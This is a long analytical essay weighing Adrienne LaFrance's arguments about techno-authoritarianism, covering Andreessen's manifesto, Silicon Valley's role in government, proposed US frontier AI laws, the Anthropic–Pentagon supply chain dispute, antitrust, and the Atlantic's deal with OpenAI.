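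In the interview with Pethokoukis, Andreessen gave the example of Starship, the SpaceX rocket, which he said officials were holding on the launchpad because it threatened some kind of bird. He complained that "there was no vote" on that trade-off. Companies, by contrast, face what the manifesto calls market discipline, meaning that a seller changes or goes out of business if buyers stay away. Buyers haven't stayed away, and he says the critics of technology are all typing on iPhones.

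Market discipline gives customers some power, but companies also affect people who are not their customers. Facebook's paying customers are advertisers, and a person whose voice is cloned with an AI tool may never have used the tool. Someone who buys a phone wants it at that price but has not thereby agreed to let its maker set the rules for public debate. As for the bird, Congress passed the Endangered Species Act in 1973 and can amend it, and courts can overrule the agencies that apply it. Starship flew again in November 2023, with federal approval.

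Andreessen still has a point that agencies settle trade-offs few voters hear about, and that nobody hears from the people who would have benefited from something never built. LaFrance is closer to him here than her tone suggests. She writes that she long leaned towards his view of regulation, and that she would much rather see market competition improve technology. She came to think regulation was necessary because the companies would not act in the public interest without it.

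Andreessen denies being a utopian and borrows the economist Brad DeLong's phrase "slouching toward Utopia" to describe his vision. Meyer (2023) disagreed in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. The denial is hard to accept, since Andreessen looks forward in the manifesto to 50 billion people, a thousandfold increase in energy use and physical goods as cheap as pencils.

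### Engineers and futurists

LaFrance traces the ideology to the years after the First World War, when a small group of scientists and engineers in New York wanted to replace representative democracy with rule by a technological elite. Their movement, technocracy, failed politically because Americans preferred Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal. She thinks its ideas outlasted it, and discusses the movement alongside Italian futurism, an artistic movement that the poet F. T. Marinetti launched in 1909 with a manifesto praising speed, struggle and machines. Marinetti published a fascist manifesto ten years later.

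Andreessen himself names Marinetti among the "patron saints" of techno-optimism and adapts a passage from the 1909 manifesto, replacing "poetry" with "technology". In his version, technology must be "a violent assault on the forces of the unknown". LaFrance writes that Andreessen's text is extremist but "not a fascist document", and that futurism did not have to become fascism. She argues that a movement that rejects tradition and holds a grievance can become a political ideology in a time of unrest.

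Andreessen did borrow from Marinetti, and he presumably liked Marinetti's tone, since he lists "aggression" among his own values. The two have less in common on politics and economics. Marinetti's manifesto glorified war, while Andreessen defends markets partly because they divert people who would otherwise "raise armies and start religions" into peaceful work. He lists dozens of patron saints, including Adam Smith. LaFrance reports that his enemies include "tradition", but the phrase in the manifesto is "blind deference to tradition". Her essay also leaves out that he names authoritarianism, monopolies and cartels as enemies, though he may not mean it.

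The comparison with the American technocrats is even weaker. They wanted engineers to plan production and to replace money with certificates for units of energy, while Andreessen thinks central planning "is doomed to fail" because planners can never know enough. He does share their impatience with elected politicians and their great confidence in people who build things. Ezra Pound's "Make it new," which LaFrance says could have been the technocrats' motto, is too general to support the parallel.

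The historian Jill Lepore has connected the same movement to Silicon Valley through Elon Musk's family. In a 2025 essay for *The New York Times*, *The Failed Ideas That Drive Elon Musk*, she pointed out that his grandfather Joshua Haldeman was a leader of the technocracy movement in Canada. This connection is firmer than a resemblance between slogans, but it concerns only Musk, who may not share his grandfather's views.

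LaFrance could have used better evidence for an antidemocratic current. Andreessen takes the phrase "techno-capital machine" from Nick Land, a British philosopher who has written at length against democracy. Barrett (2026), in *Thinking About the 'Tech Fascists' and What to Do About Them*, cites a 2009 essay in which the investor Peter Thiel wrote that freedom and democracy were incompatible. Unlike Marinetti's line about struggle and beauty, Thiel's statement is about who should rule. Coeckelbergh (2026), in *Technofascism*, goes further than LaFrance and finds "striking resemblances" between today's technological systems and historical fascism. But one can find resemblances almost anywhere, and they are persuasive only if the comparison also shows how the two things differ.

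### Whether Andreessen speaks for the industry

LaFrance presents Altman and Andreessen as examples of one ideology, but in 2023 they disagreed about AI risk. Altman signed a public statement that year saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Andreessen listed "existential risk" among the slogans of what he called a campaign against technology.

In the interview with Pethokoukis, Andreessen compared the warnings about AI to the campaign for Prohibition. Baptists wanted to ban alcohol because they believed it was evil, and bootleggers wanted the ban because they would be the only suppliers. In his comparison, the Baptists of AI sincerely expect doom, while the bootleggers are a few big companies and chief executives who want rules so expensive to follow that only two, three or four firms survive as "a permanent cartel". Andreessen therefore shares LaFrance's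 fear of a few companies controlling AI, but he expects regulation to give them that control. He has money in the start-ups such rules would hurt, though his argument could still be right.

Some people inside the leading companies are much more frightened than either of them. Solnit (2026), in *Yes They Want to Kill Us*, quotes Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research there and at OpenAI. Coxon wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it might kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives sound calmer in the press than in private. This is one person's account of colleagues' private views, but if it is roughly right, the manifesto does not describe what those executives think.

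LaFrance may still be right about their conduct. Coxon's complaint was that both companies were racing towards superintelligence anyway. Altman told *The Atlantic* in 2023 that governments would be building this technology in "a properly functioning world", but he kept building it. Years earlier, Zuckerberg had said that someone else would have made the social network if Facebook hadn't. LaFrance calls this a philosophy of inevitability, "if you can build something new, you must". Zuckerberg's reasoning is a little different and more ordinary. A company that expects its rivals to go ahead has a reason to go ahead too, even if all of them would prefer to stop.

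So the optimist and the pessimist can do the same thing, and competition explains this more simply than a shared creed does. If the pressure comes from competitors, persuading Altman to abandon a philosophy would do little, but a rule that bound all the companies might work whatever their leaders believe. LaFrance's case would be stronger if it rested more on what the companies do without asking anyone, where the evidence is good, and less on what their leaders believe, where it is mixed.

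### Technology leaders in Washington

In an early 2024 essay, LaFrance wrote that the main dangers of authoritarian technocracy were "not at this point political, at least not in the traditional sense". She was concerned with cultural power, the ability of a few people to set the rules and norms of digital life. In February she discussed the essay on The Atlantic's podcast, in an episode called *The Rise of Techno-Authoritarianism*, presented as an account of "the unelected leaders of Silicon Valley".

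Her judgement soon became outdated. Andreessen endorsed Donald Trump that July, and Musk spent more than $250 million on the election. In November, Trump named Musk and the entrepreneur Vivek Ramaswamy to lead a new Department of Government Efficiency, intended to cut the federal government (WBUR, 2024). Ramaswamy left before the work began, and by early 2025 KQED was describing Musk as leading "the dismantling of federal agencies". David Sacks, another investor, became the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. The vice president, JD Vance, was a protégé of Thiel's. Chicago Booth's *Is Silicon Valley Turning Fascist?* recounts that Vance said in 2021 that Trump should replace civil servants with "our people" and defy the courts if they objected.

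LaFrance had noticed that leading figures, Musk among them, were warming to illiberal ideas. To show this, she cited Trump's share of the vote in Silicon Valley, which rose from 20 percent in 2016 to 23 percent in 2020. That was a poor measure, because Silicon Valley's voters include its teachers and bus drivers, and more than three-quarters of them still voted for someone else. The change in 2024 was in the behaviour of a few very rich men. Adrian Daub, a Stanford professor, makes this argument in Straight White American Jesus' *Governing Without Accountability* (2026), where he describes a radicalised billionaire elite and denies that the technology world as a whole moved right. LaFrance had also treated Trump's movement and the "kings of tech" as separate threats, and did not foresee that they would join forces.

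Some observers now use stronger words than LaFrance. In a *New Yorker* article excerpted by prorevnews (2025), the historian Janis Mimura compared Silicon Valley's leaders in the new administration to the elite bureaucrats who took power in Japan before the Second World War, a case she calls "techno-fascism", or authoritarianism driven by technocrats. In Fresh Air's *'The Nerd Reich' tracks the 'unmasking of Silicon Valley's true politics'* (2026), the journalist Gil Durán argues that a small circle of billionaires and their financiers have concluded that democracy is in their way and that they should govern instead.

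The events of 2025 fit this only in part. Musk left the government after about four months and quarrelled in public with Trump, who threatened to cancel the government contracts of Musk's companies. The elected president had given Musk power over federal agencies and could take it away. FUHEM's *El auge de los tecnotiranos* (2026), a Spanish essay, holds that Silicon Valley backed Trump largely out of opportunism, appeasement or fear, though it also traces the turn to much older roots in the industry's culture. If fear was a large part of the motive, LaFrance was wrong to write that Silicon Valley's influence "easily exceeds" Washington's, because the companies would have had little reason to appease a weaker government.

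None of this makes Musk's role fully democratically accountable. Voters had chosen a president who promised during the campaign to give Musk a job, which is more consent than Facebook's users ever gave to a ranking formula. But the Senate never confirmed Musk, and people who lost services or jobs could only sue, wait for the next election, or hope that the president would change his mind.

LaFrance does not appear to have published another essay about the power of AI companies since then. On 28 April, The Atlantic (2026) released her conversation with her colleague Megan Garber about Garber's book *Screen People*. Her latest known statement about technology is a staff memo, reported by Roush on 29 September 2026, in which she welcomed the columnist Kevin Roose as one of the writers who would guide the magazine through "this revolutionary moment in tech". The memo is a hiring notice and does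 not show whether she still holds the view she took in 2024.

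## The checks LaFrance proposes and how they have fared

LaFrance has changed her mind about remedies more than about the problem. In December 2020, the month the Federal Trade Commission sued Facebook as an illegal monopoly, she wrote that it was "far too sunny and shortsighted" to think the social web could have been good with some moderation, a bit of regulation or an antitrust lawsuit. She blamed the architecture of the platforms, and advised people to consider quitting them and to build alternatives without megascale.

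A year later, in *The Largest Autocracy on Earth*, she wrote that countering Facebook required a "civil-defense strategy" as much as financial regulation, but she doubted that any group would carry it out. Boycotts by large advertisers such as Coca-Cola had "barely made a ripple", and an employee walkout would have to be large enough to stop Facebook from operating. She thought users had the most power, but when she asked whether enough of them could come together to bring the company down, she answered "Probably not."

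In 2024 LaFrance wrote that she had long resisted the idea that regulating the social web was necessary, because she expected the values that best served the public to win out in time. She had clearly lost that confidence by 2020, so she seems to have given up on the platforms before she accepted government as part of the answer. By 2024 she wanted the law to protect children from social media and to break up "monopolies and oligopolies that damage society". She thought regulation alone would not cure the "cultural rot", so she also turned to universities and individuals.

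### Europe and Eisenhower

LaFrance was still not convinced that government could regulate the social web without doing harm. Her example was Europe's right to be forgotten. Since a 2014 court ruling, people in the European Union have been able to ask a search engine to drop links from the results for their name if the information is outdated or irrelevant, even if it is true. LaFrance thinks this conflicts with American press protections and endangers the public's right to know. She could have added that Google makes the first decision on each request it receives, so a rule meant to restrain the company also gave it more control over what people can find.

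Her objection does not apply to the European Commission's powers over developers of general-purpose AI, because none of these powers hides true information from the public. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, explains that since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from these developers, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. The weakness Martino Lena finds is that the companies still partly define the terms they are checked against, including what counts as "frontier" AI, and need not disclose choices such as when they stopped testing.

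LaFrance also quotes President Eisenhower's 1961 farewell address, which warned that public policy could become "the captive of a scientific-technological elite". She fairly reads this as a warning about technocracy, but she omits the danger he had described just before it, that federal money might come to dominate the nation's scholars. Eisenhower considered the two dangers "equal and opposite", and there were signs of both in 2026.

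### Laws on frontier AI

Congress moved slowly on AI legislation. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) describes a 269-page draft from June that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Days earlier, President Trump had signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new models. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor by mid-September.

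Later proposals were stronger. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that were before Congress in early December, none of them yet law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee the evaluation of advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stricter state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Both would leave the testing to independent organisations. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models even before internal use. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal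 body that evaluates AI models, limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities.

That last power is better suited to addressing the race LaFrance complained about than anything she proposed in her essay, because it could bind all American developers at once, though not foreign ones.

The three bills would give most of their power to officials. Voters would have only indirect control, since they elect the president, who picks the Commerce Secretary, who could block a model. Liability is a more direct check. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which would presumably let an injured person sue without waiting for an official to act. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's comment on a framework from that summer, treats liability as the part that would give the other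 obligations consequences, and also as the hardest to turn into a workable standard. It adds that a requirement to test before release is only as strong as the agency enforcing it. Because there are roughly five frontier labs to cover, the government might test models faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors.

An outline of the SAFE AI Act came out on 19 November. Jacobs promised civil penalties and a law under which safety "never depends on a company's promise" in her office's announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The bill has one Republican backer. Most of its measures, apart from the secretary's emergency power to halt a model, would start only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem.

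California's 2025 law on frontier AI depends heavily on such promises. According to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, developers may write and amend their own safety standards if they act in good faith and are open about their approach. The activist group PauseAI accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3 Codex, that had not met the company's own standards, and wanted the state's attorney general to investigate. Even if the accusation is wrong, outsiders could compare OpenAI's stated standards with its published test results and take the discrepancy to an elected official, which is more than Facebook's critics could do in 2020. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that California's choices in applying the law will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad, and other governments may copy them.

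Companies are also trying to write the rules. In October, *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act as it then stood and said it might make it legally harder than it already was to stop a dangerous model. Four days after the leak, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company would revise the bill.

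This is close to what Eisenhower feared. It also partly supports Andreessen's suspicion of big companies that ask for regulation. But he expected them to ask for rules too expensive for small rivals, while Anthropic's critics thought the company had asked for too little in its draft. Anthropic backed down because people outside Congress read the draft before Congress could act on it, and they could read it only because someone leaked it.

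### The government against Anthropic

The other half of Eisenhower's warning applies to a dispute over military contracts. Anthropic sold its model Claude to the Defense Department on terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) recounts the dispute, drawing on the court's opinion. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept it, and Anthropic refused. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

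Two courts, applying different laws, have ruled differently on the designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August a federal judge in California found that it was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). She held that the Pentagon had punished the company for criticising the Pentagon's views on the use of AI (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the parallel designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing tasks the Pentagon believed the contract allowed. Anthropic said it was considering seeking further review.

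If the California judge is right, the government used a security power to punish a company for what it said, and LaFrance's doubts about government were justified. The three bills would give new powers to the same executive branch. A Commerce Secretary who can block dangerous models could also falsely label a model dangerous because the president dislikes the company that made it. That risk is a reason to require published standards, written reasons and quick appeals. It is a much weaker reason to have no regulator, since the administration had no frontier AI law to rely on when it acted against Anthropic and used a 2018 procurement law instead.

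Anthropic's side of the dispute is also awkward for LaFrance's argument, because its unelected executives were deciding what an elected government's armed forces could do with their software. The usual answer is that a supplier may decline a sale and the customer can go elsewhere. Switching was not simple for the Pentagon because, according to Dispatches, the government and its suppliers already relied heavily on Claude, but OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI quickly stepped forward. A limit on surveillance that disappears when the buyer changes supplier gives little protection to people the government might watch. In February the matter was between Hegseth and Amodei, but Congress could forbid such surveillance whoever makes the software, and voters could then reward or punish its members for doing so.

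### Competition and the cost of computing

LaFrance would rather see competition than regulation improve technology, and she wants companies broken up where monopoly prevents competition. The courts have done little to advance such breakups. In November 2025, after five years of litigation, a federal judge ruled that the Federal Trade Commission had not shown that Meta, formerly Facebook, held a monopoly, because TikTok and YouTube competed with it. Google lost a case over its dominance in search, but the judge declined to make it sell its Chrome browser, partly because chatbots had begun to compete with search engines.

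Breaking up an AI developer would raise a different problem. Training a leading model takes an enormous amount of computing, so if OpenAI were split in two, each half might be unable to afford it. If both could afford it, one more company would be competing to build leading models. LaFrance wants companies to be less powerful and more cautious, but competition may reduce both their power and their caution.

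Regulation could achieve some of what she wants from competition without breaking companies up. *From Private Bads to Public Goods* argues that governments have historically combined antitrust with public utility regulation, which requires a company to serve everyone on equal terms, charge fair prices and work with other companies' services. The essay is about Facebook, Google and Amazon, but the idea applies fairly easily to chatbot companies. Under such rules, a chatbot company could not cut off a business for competing with a partner, and it might have to let users take their history to a rival.

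Open-weight models are the most practical form of competition so far. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with the right hardware can run and modify the model, and no company can withdraw it. The best open-weight models are months behind the leading closed ones, but they are good enough for much of what worried LaFrance in 2023, such as companionship and persuasion. A school or newspaper could run its own chatbot and decide what it promotes. The delay matters more if the concern is who will build superintelligence first, because the leading company would make the decisions about building it while everyone else catches up.

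Open weights also make the proposed laws harder to enforce. The government can order a company to stop serving a closed model, but once thousands of people have copies of an open one, nobody can turn it off. Openness reduces companies' power by making models harder for anyone to control, including voters who might want to do so through a regulator.

### Universities

LaFrance wants universities to lead again in developing technologies "for the good of humankind". She suggests that Harvard, Stanford and MIT form a consortium, and points out that their endowments total roughly $110 billion.

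A university spends only a small part of its endowment each year so that the rest can keep growing. At a typical payout of 5 percent, $110 billion yields about $5.5 billion a year. The universities already use that money for salaries, student aid and research, and donors have restricted much of the capital to particular purposes. If the three universities could free a tenth of the payout, the consortium would have about $550 million a year.

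The companies have far more money to draw on. LaFrance wrote in 2021 that advertisers had paid Facebook $54 billion in the first half of that year, nearly ten times the annual payout of the three endowments and almost a hundred times the consortium's share. That figure is income rather than spending on AI, and it predates the AI boom, but Meta is one of the companies the consortium would have to match, and it could not afford to do so for long.

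It could do a great deal with $550 million if it did not try to build the largest models. Researchers could test the companies' models, build smaller ones for public purposes and train people who might otherwise go straight into industry. Meta helped to shape the questions in the Facebook studies around the 2020 election, which is a warning for researchers who test companies' models. Universities can produce evidence about a company but cannot force the company to open its systems, so they need a law that gives them access if they are to be a useful check.

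Universities are not very independent of government either. In 2025 the Trump administration froze more than $2 billion in research grants to Harvard after the university rejected its demands. Eisenhower had warned about this kind of pressure through federal money. Technology also doesn't become democratic just because a university develops it; the original technocrats had an office at Columbia in 1932.

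### Voting with attention

LaFrance ends the 2024 essay by saying that "we vote with our attention" and should not give it to people who will use it against us. This is largely right about the social web. Facebook sold users' attention to advertisers, so anyone who spent less time there gave it a little less to sell. But the vote was weak because, as she had admitted in 2021, one person's absence cost the company almost nothing.

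The metaphor works less well for AI, because companies also earn money from subscriptions and from contracts with businesses and governments. An employee whose company has bought an AI system may have to use it every day, and a job applicant may never learn that software ranked the applications. Neither can withhold attention in a way the developer would notice, because the developer's customer is the employer. In the dispute over Claude, the people with the most to lose from mass surveillance would not have been users. LaFrance concedes that people may be unable to reject their workplace's surveillance software, but then recommends that they define ideals and agree on norms.

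Norms can still help where a group makes the decision. LaFrance wants people to challenge the use of apps and YouTube in classrooms and the ubiquity of phones among adolescents. Since her essay, many US states have restricted phones in schools. Parents and teachers had demanded these restrictions, which no single family could have brought about by giving up its own phones. At work, a union can win terms that an individual employee cannot. Hollywood screenwriters went on strike for nearly five months in 2023, withholding labor the studios needed rather than their attention, and won a contract under which studios cannot require them to use AI.

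When a government uses AI to handle a benefits claim, the claimant cannot turn to a union or a rival agency. The useful rights in that situation are older ones, to receive reasons for the decision and to appeal to a person who can change it. LaFrance does not discuss these rights, although they are closer to democratic accountability than deleting an app is.

### The press and *The Atlantic*

The press is another check, though LaFrance practises it more than she proposes it. Reporters can tell people with formal power something they did not know, as they did with the Facebook documents and Anthropic's draft bill, but they have little power to compel companies. They depend on leaks, on companies that would prefer to keep quiet, and on owners and revenue.

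*The Atlantic* has ties to the industry that LaFrance criticises. Its majority owner since 2017 has been Emerson Collective, Laurene Powell Jobs's company. Her fortune came largely from Apple and Disney shares she inherited from Steve Jobs, Apple's co-founder. In May 2024 the magazine announced a partnership with OpenAI that covered the use of its articles in OpenAI's products. About four months earlier, LaFrance had written in the magazine that "our intellectual output is not a mere training manual" for AI that would mimic and plagiarise people.

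The agreement does not directly contradict that sentence, since an AI company that pays for a licence has at least asked for permission. But it asked the publisher rather than the staff, and the union representing *Atlantic* staff publicly objected that management had not been open with them about what the deal involved. Some of LaFrance's colleagues could therefore make much the same complaint about their employer as she makes about technology companies.

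The magazine's deal with OpenAI gives readers a reason to look carefully at what it publishes about the company and what it leaves out. LaFrance's essays all came before the deal, so there is no good reason to think it shaped them, and the magazine soon ran a critical article about the agreement by one of its own editors. Other people can also check her claims about who controls OpenAI and how Facebook ranked its posts, so a conflict of interest cannot make those claims wrong. The deal supports one part of her case. In 2020 she wrote that no news organisation could compete with the scale of the social web, and four years later hers was among the publishers that decided to do business with OpenAI.
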